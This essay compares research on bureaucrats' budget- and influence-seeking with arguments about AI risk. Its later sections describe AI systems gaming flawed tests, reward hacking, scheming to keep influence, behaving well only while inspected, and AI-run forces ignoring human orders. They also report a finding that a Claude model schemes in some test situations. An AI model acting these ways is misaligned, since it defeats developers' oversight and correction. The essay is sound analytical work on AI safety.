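Niskanen defended his assumption of a passive sponsor. He argued that legislators who care most about a service tend to join the committee that oversees it, and that the committee can then present the whole legislature with a yes-or-no choice. Miller and Moe replied that research on budgeting describes appropriations committees as frugal. They also argued that if a committee does want too much of a service, much of the blame for big government belongs to the legislature.

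The conclusion also changes if officials want something other than a large total budget. Suppose the head of Niskanen's bureau prefers money left over after costs, which he can spend on comfortable offices or unnecessary assistants. He would make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of the efficient 20 units for 1,600 and keep 800 as an agency rent (what an agent earns beyond the necessary pay because the principal can't see everything). The sponsor still gains nothing, even though the bureau's output looks exactly right. Niskanen adopted a more complex set of motives for officials in 1975 and later called his book's framework clearly incomplete (Niskanen 1996).

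Private contractors would not necessarily be an improvement over public bureaus. In Miller and Moe's version of the model with an open committee, a profit-seeking monopolist would supply only 13 units and leave the sponsor a gain of about 178, compared with 625 from the bureau.

### Do officials want bigger budgets?

Niskanen's model predicts that if a service becomes cheaper to provide, the bureau will expand so much that its total budget rises. Researchers can test this without knowing officials' motives. In the example, if the cost falls to $10Q + Q^2$, output rises from 40 to 45 and the budget from 2,400 to 2,475. A sponsor that bought the efficient amount at cost would instead spend less than before, 731 rather than 800. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), the first direct test of the model, found that existing research on government supported neither this kind of prediction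 nor a related one about the demand for public employees.

Blais and Dion (1991), in *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat*, gathered two decades of evidence on the subject. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), which cites their summaries, calls the record mixed and notes that every test must make an assumption about how the sponsor oversees the bureau. A flat budget may mean that the bureau's head didn't want more or that the sponsor refused. Evidence about what officials want, and what they gain from growth, avoids some of this difficulty.

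In *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?*, the political scientist Julie Dolan (2002) compared the spending preferences of the American government's senior executives with those of the public. Government Executive (2002) reported that the executives were more frugal than the public on 13 of 15 programmes, all except the environment and foreign aid. For example, 47 percent of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, but fewer than 10 percent of the executives did.

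This is good evidence that senior officials don't want a larger government in general. It is weaker evidence about what they want for their own bureaus, since an official who wants more money for his own programme has good reason to want less for other programmes. Senior executives also earn more than most people and may be less worried about their pensions.

Officials might have little reason to want growth. In *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, Johnson and Libecap (1989) compared the pay of American federal white-collar employees in 1980 and 1985 across 45 agencies. Only one of their many tests showed that pay rose faster in growing agencies. Even in that test, an agency would have had to double in size for its employees to earn 4.4 percent more, and the link disappeared when they left out the Department of Defense. Robert Young, in a chapter of Blais and Dion's book,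 also found only a weak connection between growing budgets and officials' careers.

Civil service rules explain much of this. Federal employees are on a national pay scale, promotion depends heavily on seniority, and agencies can hire outsiders at many levels. In Parkinson's story, A is promoted because he has acquired six subordinates, but in the actual civil service he might have been promoted through seniority without them.

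But these are averages for a whole workforce, and A's boss may be in a different position. Boyle and Rademaker (2016), in *Are Bureaucrats Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, studied the chief executives of 69 New Zealand city and district councils between 2006 and 2010. Chief executives earned more where the council collected more money per resident in property taxes and new borrowing, even after the researchers adjusted for population, area and house prices. Councils' spending on additional staff accounted for the whole link. Chief executives did not earn detectably more where the local economy was doing well, measured by new car registrations.

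Chief executives might earn more at councils with more staff because those councils provide better services and are harder to run. Boyle and Rademaker think this less likely but admit they can't rule it out. They note that more people voted in local elections after spending on staff went up, and high turnout tends to mean that voters are unhappy with the people in office. A free-spending group of councillors could also explain the link, by both hiring more people and paying the chief executive generously. Still, this is the best evidence here that officials gain from growth, and it concerns those with the most power to cause it.

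### Influence without size

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, offered a rival account in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). He argued that senior officials have little to gain from a larger budget. They have to fight for the money, but the benefits go mostly to other people, such as junior staff who gain new posts or contractors who gain new business. Senior officials would rather do interesting work in a small, collegial group close to political power, such as advising a minister, than supervise thousands of clerks. So they reshape their bureaus, keeping the policy work and handing the routine work to separate agencies, local governments or private firms, a strategy Dunleavy called bureau-shaping.

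It explains why senior officials in Britain's central departments largely cooperated when, from 1988, the government moved much of the civil service's routine work into semi-independent executive agencies. Niskanen's budget maximizers should have fought to keep those staff. The two accounts also apply to different kinds of bureau. A department that passes most of its money on to others can lose a large part of its budget without losing any interesting jobs, while a prison service that loses money has to cut prison officers.

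Dunleavy's officials still seek influence, which is the most important point for Christiano's claim. They give up size to get closer to decisions. In a study of staff numbers, they would count as evidence against influence-seeking, even if they had more say over policy than before. So Christiano's claim about influence could hold even if Niskanen was wrong about budgets.

Federal employees in the United States are another example of gains that do not depend on size. *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) reports that their average pay stayed between 1.22 and 1.39 times that of state and local employees from 1949 to 1990, although state and local governments grew far faster. These averages don't adjust for differences in workers' skills. Johnson and Libecap credit lobbying by the employees' unions, which gave more campaign money to members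 of the committees that dealt with the civil service. Supervisors also raised pay by classifying jobs at higher grades than the work deserved. Between 1980 and 1985, this added about 3 percent to the typical employee's pay beyond what Congress had authorized.

### Growth that nobody inside the bureau sought

Governments also grow because voters want more from them, new laws create duties, or there are more people to serve. Kiewiet recalls in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* that many early observers saw the growth of the public sector as a welcome result of increasing affluence and a desire for social progress.

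One way to separate these causes is to break a bureau's staff into parts. For an office that pays benefits,

$$\text{staff} = \text{population} \times \text{claims per person} \times \text{staff per claim}$$

Suppose the office starts with 1,000 employees. The population grows by 10 percent, and a new law raises the number of claims per person by 20 percent. The office then needs 1,320 employees to work at the same rate as before. If it has 1,500, population growth and the new law explain 320 of the 500 new posts. The other 180 could be a sign of empire-building, though Parkinson would have counted all 500 that way.

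Johnson and Libecap report that federal civilian employment in the United States grew by 63 percent between 1949 and 1990. The population grew by about two-thirds over the same period, so the number of federal employees per person hardly changed. Private employment grew by 131 percent. State and local government employment grew by 292 percent, but much of that growth was in schools and universities, which had to teach the large generation born after the Second World War. The federal figure leaves out the contractors and grant recipients whom the government pays, so the government's reach could have grown much more than its workforce.

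The accounting can also understate how much bureaus cause their own growth. Niskanen expected bureaus to spend a lot of time promoting demand for their services, together with the firms and workers who supply the bureaus. If the benefits office had lobbied for the law that brought in more claims, it would be partly responsible for the new posts. But more staff per claim isn't always padding, since the office may be checking claims more carefully. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find out who proposed each new duty and whether the staff shrank again when the work went away.

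Surveys of public employees also find little desire for growth. Johnson and Libecap cite a survey of Michigan voters in which state employees, like the general electorate, preferred to reduce state spending. Public employees wanted slightly more local spending, while voters with private jobs wanted less. Johnson and Libecap also cite a chapter by Blais, Blake and Dion, which found that American public employees leaned only modestly towards Democratic candidates.

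### How often agencies die

Growth matters less for Christiano's claim if governments regularly close the bureaus that grow. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) suggests that closures are rare. Kaufman found that 148 (85 percent) of the 175 American executive branch organizations he traced from 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) reached almost the opposite conclusion, finding that 62 percent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997.

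The results differ mainly because Kaufman began with existing agencies and Lewis began with new ones. Suppose a government sets up ten agencies a year for 50 years. Half of them close after two years and the other half are permanent. At the end, there are 250 permanent agencies and ten short-lived ones. A researcher who follows these 260 from then on will find that 96 percent survive. Another who looks back at all 500 will find that 48 percent have already closed. Both figures are correct, but the first leaves out nearly all the agencies that die young, including any that opened and closed between two snapshots.

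Kaufman looked mainly at organizations inside the established departments, while Lewis included independent agencies and others outside them. Kaufman was also willing to count an organization as surviving after it had changed its name or moved to another department, which raises the measured survival rate.

Established bureaus rarely die, so differences in survival can do little to change the mix of bureaus. Suppose half of Kaufman's organizations had been influence-seeking, and that only 10 percent of those died in 50 years, compared with 20 percent of the others. The influence-seeking share would have risen from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If influence-seeking bureaus come to dominate a government, they must do it mostly by growing, or by surviving their first few years when many others do not.

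Neither study measured whether pushy agencies last longer, but Lewis found that an agency was in more danger when opponents of the politicians who had created it came to power. Survival therefore depends partly on who wins elections, which most agencies can do little about. An agency could still protect itself by winning support in both parties, and it would be useful to know whether agencies that tried this outlived the rest.

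### The cuts of 2025

The Trump administration's attempt to shrink many bureaus at once in 2025 is a more direct test of their power. Federal employment fell by 327,000, or about 11 percent, between its peak in October 2024 and January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service, reported that about 317,000 employees left during 2025 and 68,000 joined. The US Agency for International Development, which had run most American foreign aid for over 60 years, stopped operating as a separate agency in July 2025.

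The bureaus did not stop this. Unions, state governments and other groups sued, and judges delayed some of the layoffs, but in July 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the administration to go ahead with large ones. Meanwhile, immigration enforcement expanded because the president wanted it to and Congress funded it. Which bureaus grew and which shrank depended on what the politicians in charge wanted, which is hard to reconcile with Niskanen's assumption that the sponsor is passive.

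Johnson and Libecap's research from decades earlier helps explain why federal employees could not protect their jobs. These employees were no more likely to vote than comparable private-sector workers, and they lived all over the country, so few members of Congress depended on their votes. Their unions had done well by lobbying for pay and working rules, which cost each taxpayer little and provoked no organized opposition. Such lobbying works best when few people are paying attention, so it was probably much less useful against a president who had made cutting the workforce a public goal.

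We can't tell from one determined administration how bureaus fare against ordinary politicians, who have other priorities and may give up when a cut proves difficult. Staff numbers are also an incomplete measure of what the bureaus lost, because contractors may take over some of the work and a later government can hire people again. The Admiralty lost a much larger share of its staff after 1918, but it never shrank back to its pre-war size in the years for which ministers gave figures.

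The way the government made the cuts may also have changed who works in the bureaus. Most of the people who left in 2025 retired or accepted offers to resign. Such offers appeal most to employees who can easily find good jobs elsewhere. Those who stayed may therefore depend more on their jobs, as Michels's party officials did, and have stronger reasons to defend them.

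## Arguments from human agents to AI agents

Christiano's argument about AI in *What failure looks like* has four steps, and the human evidence supports some of them much better than others. One step is that people can suppress influence-seekers only while they can outthink them. The 2025 cuts to the American bureaus fit badly with this claim, because the bureaus knew far more about their own work than the politicians who cut them, and this knowledge did not protect them.

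### Doing well in order to gain influence

Christiano notes that performing well is a good way to gain influence. In a comment, he imagines an AI system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that it needs good training results to get them, and training would then favour it. Developers can therefore learn little from a high score about why a system scored well.

Research on human organizations supports a modest version of this step. In tournament models, a contestant who wants power as well as pay acquires more skill than his rival. At AT&T, managers who combined a need for power with certain other traits rose further, but this pattern did not hold among engineers.

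The step can hold even if influence-seekers do no better than the other good performers. Suppose 1,000 candidates include 40 who do a job well because they care about it, 60 who do it equally well because they want influence, and 900 who do it badly. Keeping only those who do well raises the share of influence-seekers from 6 to 60 percent. The result depends on the ratio of influence-seekers to people who care about the job among those who do well. We can learn almost nothing about that ratio for AI from human careers, because firms have plenty of honest, competent people to choose from.

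Christiano says he doesn't know how often training will produce influence-seekers. He worries that they could be common because many different goals make influence useful, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. He is reassured that a system might learn to do roughly what people want before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

### Seeming nice

People could respond by giving more power to systems that seem nice and straightforward. Christiano argues that seeming nice would then become the best way to gain power, and that a careless test could make things worse, because influence-seekers would learn to game it.

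Some people succeed this way. German managers were more manipulative than other employees but about as agreeable. In Babiak's study, people who scored high on psychopathy were rated as good communicators despite poor appraisals. But human manipulators rarely fool everyone, and their subordinates are the least likely to be fooled.

Testing for niceness can still screen out most schemers. Suppose a firm's candidates include 100 clumsy schemers and ten skilled ones, and a test catches 90 percent of the clumsy and 10 percent of the skilled. Ten clumsy and nine skilled schemers remain, so almost half are now skilled, compared with one in eleven before. If the firm repeats the test, about one clumsy and eight skilled schemers remain, and further rounds catch hardly anyone. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that if developers train away AI systems that noticeably chase reward,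 they may be left with influence-seekers that are harder to spot.

People can also benefit from good behaviour that is only a pretence. An official who behaves honestly for 30 years only to keep his post has still provided 30 years of honest service. Christiano accepts this, and expects influence-seeking AI systems to provide useful services and sensible advice for a long time. The danger comes when good behaviour no longer helps these systems gain or keep influence. In his scenario, that happens once people have automated so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster.

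### Suppressors who know less

Human suppressors often know less than the people they suppress. Parliament cut the Admiralty's staff by almost three-quarters after the First World War without knowing more about naval administration than the Admiralty. In Miller and Moe's model, a committee that doesn't know a bureau's costs can still get the best possible deal by making the bureau state its terms first. The national unions that removed local leaders in California relied on money and authority. Christiano's third step is therefore too strong as a claim about people, at least where the suppressor can set the rules or dismiss the other side.

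But authority can replace knowledge only while other people carry out orders. Christiano describes a future in which military leaders give an order to a largely automated force and find that the force ignores it. The Admiralty's clerks left when Parliament stopped paying them, so Parliament never faced this problem with the Admiralty.

If AI systems become too sophisticated for people to check, other AI systems will have to do the checking. Christiano's last step is to argue that these automated "immune systems" will face the same pressure towards influence-seeking. Guards are a danger to human rulers. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) cites research by the political scientist Milan Svolik on authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008, which found that most leaders left office by unconstitutional means and that people inside the ruling elite were responsible in more than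 two-thirds of those cases.

However, rivals who want power for themselves can still check each other. The two parties in the printers' union both wanted power, so each exposed the other's mistakes. Rival Chinese factions also restrained each other for years. This kind of check fails if the rivals cooperate, as the SPD leaders did. Christiano's last step therefore shows that automated checkers could be influence-seekers too, but it doesn't show that they would side with the systems they check.

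Even Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman added in the comments that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo much of the earlier damage.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He treated an AI system as an agent, one who carries out a task for a principal, and argued that economists already know much about what goes wrong in such relationships. Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers on the subject.

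The principal may get less of what she wants, in addition to paying an agency rent. Hanson thinks it plausible that both losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If so, and AI let us do twice as much, we would lose about twice as much to imperfect agents and still come out ahead. As Hanson reads it, Christiano's scenario requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that we end up far worse off. Hanson knew of nothing in the research that supports this.

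Principal-agent research has also not found that smarter agents are worse for their principals, other things being equal. Most models assume a perfectly rational agent, who reasons correctly in every situation and is in that sense infinitely smart, yet the agent typically earns only modest rents.

An invented example shows why. A ruler's estate brings in 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. The chance of a good year is 80 percent if her steward works hard and 40 percent if he doesn't, and hard work costs him the equivalent of 10. She sees only the harvest and can't fine him, so she offers a bonus for good years. Hard work raises his chance of getting the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus has to be 25 to make up for the 10 that the work costs him. On average he receives 20 for work that costs him 10, so his rent is 10, and he can't get more by being clever. An abler steward,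 whose cost for the same work was 5, would need a bonus of only 12.5 and earn a rent of 5. The ruler would then keep 70 a year on average instead of 60.

Hanson asks us to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage the kingdom. He argues that it is far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing a smarter agent, or if all the candidates became smarter. It is even less obvious that the child would do worst with the smartest possible agents, and Hanson suspects the opposite. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents has to explain why.

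His own list of what makes agency harder offers some possible reasons. It includes information and actions that the agent can hide, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. Intelligence isn't on the list, but more capable AI systems may be better at hiding what they do and at coordinating with each other. However, developers can copy AI systems, which should make any one of them easier to replace.

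Hanson also thought it was too early to work on the problem, because nobody knew what powerful AI would look like. That part of his reply is now outdated. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that only works for the test cases.

### Advisers who took the throne

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered that real child monarchs often suffered badly at the hands of their agents. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong also mentioned the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest, although he was 27 by then. Armstrong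 argued that Hanson drew on economic research about settings where strong institutions punish agents who go too far, and that most of this research is irrelevant without such institutions.

The steward example leaves out the same danger. Suppose the steward can also try to seize the estate. He gains 1,000 if he succeeds and loses 100 if he fails, perhaps through exile. With a 5 percent chance of success, he expects to lose 45 by trying, so he keeps working for his rent of 10. Once his chance passes 10 percent, he does better to try. At 20 percent he expects to gain 120, which is more than the estate earns even in a good year, so the ruler can't afford to pay him enough to stay loyal. A more capable steward is therefore better for the ruler only while he has little chance of replacing her.

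Economists have mostly ignored the possibility that an agent will try to replace its principal. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, point out that research on such relationships has always taken for granted who is the principal and who is the agent, which makes little sense in a dictatorship. They are developing a model in which the agent can try to become the principal. Gehlbach previews the results in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*. A bumbling ruler who would probably lose a contest for power does best with no deputy, which is how Idi Amin ruled Uganda. Most rulers choose deputies of middling competence, as Stalin did with Molotov. Only a very able ruler, such as Atatürk in Turkey, can safely rely on a very able deputy.

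This is nearly the opposite of what Hanson expected for the child monarch, since few twelve-year-olds could win a contest for power. But the result is theoretical, and Gehlbach chose his historical examples to illustrate it. Konstantin Sonin co-wrote an earlier model of dictators and their viziers, which he called a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but isn't useful for precise estimates.

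Commenters objected that Armstrong had picked only children who lost their thrones. Plenty of adult rulers lost theirs too, so the useful question is whether children lost them more often. Kokkonen and Sundell provide some of the missing figures, from 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800:

| How the throne passed on | Monarchs | Average age at accession | Deposed by domestic opponents |
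|---|---|---|---|
| To the eldest son (primogeniture) | 451 | 26 | 16% |
| By election | 386 | 30 | 49% |
| To the eldest brother | 124 | 35 | 57% |

Domestic opponents deposed about a third of these monarchs, so a list of deposed children proves very little. In one version of the analysis, each extra year of age at accession raised the risk by about 2 percent, so a king crowned at 32 faced a risk about 50 percent higher than a king crowned at 12. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that nobles were more loyal to a young king because he could reward them for longer. But when they used another scholar's list of depositions, the link with age was too weak to detect, and neither version tested children separately from young adults.

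Counting depositions may also miss the case that matters most for AI, in which a ruler keeps the title but loses control. Kokkonen and Sundell treat a regent as the child ruler's servant, so a boy who kept his crown while a regent made every decision counts as a survivor. The leaders Christiano describes, who keep nominal authority over forces that no longer obey them, would also count as survivors.

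Historians disagree about how badly child kings fared. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), reigns that began in childhood almost always brought instability. History Today's *Minor Monarchs* calls this picture too simple. Between 500 and 1500, nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium came to the throne before the age of 15, and nobles had often sworn to support them long before. Both accounts can be right, because a child's agents can stay loyal while the kingdom is in turmoil. After Henry III became king of England at nine in 1216, his elderly regent William Marshal, the most famous knight of his time, fought a civil war for him.

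### Modest rents, growing shares

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked at what economic research on agency implies for AI, and asked Christiano whether his scenario requires enormous rents. He said it doesn't, and that he expects AI systems to earn ordinary rents, which add up until the systems have more influence over the future than people do.

Suppose people own wealth of 100 and earn 5 percent on it each year. They pay 1 of this to AI agents as rent and spend the other 4. The agents start with nothing and reinvest everything at the same 5 percent. People's wealth and spending never fall, but after about 37 years the agents own as much as the people do. Human agents seldom accumulate this much, partly because they spend most of what they earn and eventually die. The calculation assumes that the law lets AI systems own property, or that somebody holds it for them.

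Hanson had mentioned that AI systems might save and eventually control most capital, but he set this aside as a well-known concern different from Christiano's. The two therefore disagree less about rents than they seemed to. They still disagree about what happens next, because Christiano also expects that influence-seeking systems could come into violent conflict with people. Rents don't measure that danger. Carlier and Davidson point out that economists don't count it as an agency rent if an agent uses her pay to buy a gun and later shoots the principal.

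They also question how much Hanson can conclude from the lack of bad news about smart agents. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Almost all models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they can't represent a disaster that nobody foresaw. A "perfectly rational" steward in these models only chooses correctly between working and not working, and can't think of a new action.

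Hanson answered that principals in the real world are often unaware of what their agents might do. If this caused many problems that existing models couldn't explain, economists would have had good reason to add unawareness to their models. Economists had told Carlier and Davidson that little can be learned from such models because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. Hanson replied that this is also true of supply and demand models, which are still useful.

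He has a point about ordinary surprises, but those come from agents about as intelligent as their principals. Economists had little practical reason to study much smarter agents, so their silence about them is only weak evidence that such agents are safe. It isn't evidence that they are dangerous, and Carlier and Davidson don't claim that it is. They think new models could help estimate AI agents' rents, which might fall if copies compete with each other and rise if tasks are harder to monitor.

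### Losing influence without a rival

In all these arguments, somebody gains influence because they want it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system sought power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

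Workers have received about 60 percent of America's national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Firms produce what ordinary people want because those people have money to spend, and they have it mainly because firms need their work. States also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonizing his security forces, since they can refuse orders or let someone else overthrow him.

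If AI systems do this work more cheaply, each of these needs weakens. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People in general could lose their leverage even if every system did exactly as its owner asked and, in Hanson's terms, earned no rent.

Curve's token holders and Michels's party members also gave up influence for convenience on a smaller scale, but they could still withhold their tokens or subscriptions. Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens when people no longer have anything to withhold.

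Their closest evidence about whole countries is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar income rather than on taxes. Such governments tend to depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But people don't always lose influence when their government has oil income. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. However, Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither.

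Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on one institution to make up for the failure of another. If a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. The companies could also use their wealth to influence the government before it acted.

Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that most people would lose influence than that everyone would. If AI systems obey their owners, the owners still have influence, and the immediate result is a society run by a few people, which is bad but not a loss of human control. For the owners to lose influence too, competition would have to force them to hand over decisions they would rather make themselves. That seems plausible for a firm with many rivals, but less obvious for a government or company that has already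 beaten its competitors.

### Weak motives or strong checks

Most human agents don't ruin their principals, and the dispute is about why. Perhaps few of them want power badly enough to try, or perhaps many would try if rivals, courts and their dependence on other people didn't deter them. Hanson's evidence fits the second explanation, because the agents in economic models are usually entirely selfish and keep to their contracts only because it is in their interest.

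Some evidence suggests that people's motives to seek power are weak. Many qualified Wikipedia editors don't want to be administrators, and American senior executives were mostly less keen on government spending than the public was. But motives that are weak across a population can be strong among those who reach the top. Power may also change how people behave, since Bendahan's student leaders became much more selfish when they had more power over people who couldn't retaliate.

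Europe's monarchies provide a rough test of incentives, because changes in succession law altered what ambitious people stood to gain without obviously making them less ambitious. Within the same countries, monarchs were about 66 percent less likely to be deposed under primogeniture than under election. Kokkonen and Sundell explain that nobles knew whom to rally around, and that a son could wait for his father to die, while a brother of about the king's age could not. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons.

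The test is limited because only twelve of the states changed their succession rules, and kings who were already secure may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture. The test also found no detectable drop in risk when a particular country acquired a parliament, even though countries with parliaments deposed their monarchs less often. Still, the difference under primogeniture is large and hard to explain if weak motives were what kept kings safe.

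Kokkonen and Sundell's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* compares a democracy to a web of institutions that check one another, and a dictatorship to an arch that falls when someone removes its keystone. The 2020 American election shows that such institutions can restrain a strongly motivated person. Donald Trump refused to concede and tried to overturn the results in several states. According to OUPblog, judges, senior Justice Department officials and local Republican officials resisted, and he had to leave office.

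That check worked because many people in different jobs could each say no. It would be weaker if one company's AI system did all those jobs, since copies of the same system might all make the same decision. Courts also need a punishment that people fear. In the steward example, if the penalty for failure rises from 100 to 1,000, he needs about a 50 percent chance of success rather than 10 percent before he tries to seize the estate. It is unclear what would deter an AI system that doesn't fear exile or prison, although developers can shut it down or retrain it if they catch it in time.

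Primogeniture also kept princes loyal by promising them the whole kingdom later, and loyalty of that kind would not be reassuring in an AI. An influence-seeking system that expected people to hand over more and more decisions would have a similar reason to wait. We could then infer from years of good conduct that waiting had worked so far, but we would learn little about what the system would do once it no longer needed our approval.

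## How training a model differs from promoting a person

A person already has ambitions when being considered for promotion, but an AI system's motives, as far as it has any, come largely from the same process that determines which of its tendencies survive. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to predict the outcome of that process. In their account, a tendency gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets it selected. This could favour tendencies that seek influence, but also many that don't.

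### How a tendency gains influence

This model describes competition among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI system that affect what the system does. A pattern is influential if, in many situations, the system would act quite differently without it. This definition is much narrower than what Christiano meant by influence.

The main example is a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs. It learns through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here the reward is the number of tests the program passes, plus a score from a second AI system that judges the work.

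Suppose one pattern makes the agent solve the problem, while another makes it work out which answer the test will mark correct and give that. Both earn full marks on most tasks, but only the second earns them when a test contains a mistake. The training algorithm strengthens whatever made the higher-scoring attempt more likely, so the second pattern gains influence. The developers never wanted this, and the agent may know nothing about its training.

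Mallen and Shlegeris predict whether a pattern will last by asking what it would make the agent do, and whether those actions would help the pattern keep its influence once the system is in use. The answer can depend on the agent's abilities. For example, a pattern might favour high numbers in the log file where developers record the reward. If the agent can't edit the file, its best way to get high numbers is to pass the tests, so the pattern spreads. But an agent that can edit the file may instead waste effort on edits that training doesn't reward.

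They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that the system expects to lead to some result. The term only summarises behaviour, and nothing in the network has to resemble a human desire. The result can be as trivial as a closing bracket after every opening one.

Models with any of several motivations would do equally well on the coding tasks. A reward-seeker pursues reward itself, or something very close to it. An influence-seeker, in Mallen and Shlegeris's narrow sense, pursues its own influence over what the released system does. A schemer wants some outcome after release, such as a world full of paperclips, and seeks influence to bring it about. All three would game a faulty test, so developers can't tell them apart by their training scores.

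Developers could learn more from an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The table shows what each motivation would lead a capable system to do:

| Motivation | Faulty test in training | Honest test | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Games it | Takes the reward | Probably keeps doing whatever would score well |
| Its own influence | Games it | Refuses, to avoid removal | Tries to stay in use |
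| A long-term goal | Games it | Usually refuses, to avoid removal | Tries to gain long-term power |
| Doing what developers intended | Writes correct code and loses marks | Refuses | Does what developers intended |

An honest test can therefore catch a reward-seeker, but influence-seekers and schemers give the same answer as an obedient system. They also best fit Christiano's description, since both act to keep their influence. Only the obedient system in the table loses marks in training, so a flawed reward is dangerous even if nobody has added a bad motive.

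Instead of any of these, training may produce a collection of narrow habits, perhaps one for each kind of scoring rule. These could earn just as much reward, and some models with such habits would do nothing ambitious after release. Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to favour more general motivations, because a habit that suits one kind of task doesn't help with a new one. But developers may use so few kinds of reward that a handful of habits is enough.

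### What the model leaves out

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of mostly human-written text. Many of its tendencies start in this stage, called pretraining. Today's models are far from earning the highest possible reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many finish training without using some tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. A model can therefore end up with a motivation that earns slightly less reward than others, if that motivation was common enough when reinforcement learning began.

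The order of events matters too. An agent penalized early on for a crude trick may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model predicts little if the outcome of training depends heavily on such accidents.

Developers also inspect a system before release, and retrain or abandon it if they dislike what they see. Many bad patterns that raise the reward, such as gaming a test, look bad in an inspection. Inspections help less with influence-seekers and schemers, which have a reason to behave well whenever they suspect they are being inspected.

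The model's biggest omission may be reflection. Oliver Habryka, who commented on the post, expects a powerful system's own thinking to be one of the main influences on its motives. A manager who has chased promotion for twenty years may ask himself why and stop. A system that thought about its motives might similarly drop a habit it learned in training, or it might turn a vague preference for high scores into a long-term plan.

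### Counting possible goals

Christiano worries that many goals make influence useful, while few match what developers intend. Mallen and Shlegeris make a similar counting argument that countless long-term goals would lead a system to scheme, while far fewer motivations amount to seeking reward. If all of them earn the same reward, a schemer looks more likely than a reward-seeker.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that a similar count would lead us to expect neural networks to fail on anything new. Of the functions that fit any set of training examples, far more give nonsense on other inputs than give sensible answers. Yet trained networks routinely answer new questions sensibly.

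The number of possible goals means little unless we know how likely training is to reach each one. Suppose 1,000 scheming goals and one honest motivation would all earn perfect scores. If training is equally likely to reach each of them, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of scheming. If it is 100,000 times more likely to reach the honest motivation than any particular scheming goal, the odds are 100 to 1 against scheming.

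Defenders of the argument can reply that we should count settings of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than goals or functions. More settings may produce a simple general rule than one with a long list of exceptions, so counting this way doesn't imply that networks fail on new questions. The dispute is then about whether scheming is simple for networks.

Training could favor schemers or work against them. A schemer can pursue the same goal in every situation, and that goal might take few weights to represent. But it also has to work out that a good score serves that goal, while a reward-seeker skips this step and a narrow habit needs hardly any reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a schemer may spend all of training pursuing reward. The parts that pursue anything else would then go unused and might gradually disappear, leaving a reward-seeker.

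The sceptics are right that merely counting possible bad goals is nearly worthless. But flawed rewards are still a concern, however many bad goals there are, because the problem requires only that some unintended motivation gets more reward than the intended one and that training finds it.

### Dispositions instead of applicants

A firm chooses among people who already have characters and ambitions, and some of them apply because they want power. AI models don't apply for their jobs, so self-selection, which could explain much of the human pattern, has no direct counterpart in training. This is a reason to expect fewer influence-seekers among AI models than among directors.

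On the other hand, pretraining gives a model plenty of material about human ambition, and a model can acquire values that it later acts to protect. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus schemes in some test situations to promote animal welfare or avoid harm, though it rarely schemes in general. A firm can also look for someone who is already honest. Developers have to produce honesty through their own training, and if the reward favours something else, it affects every model they train with it.

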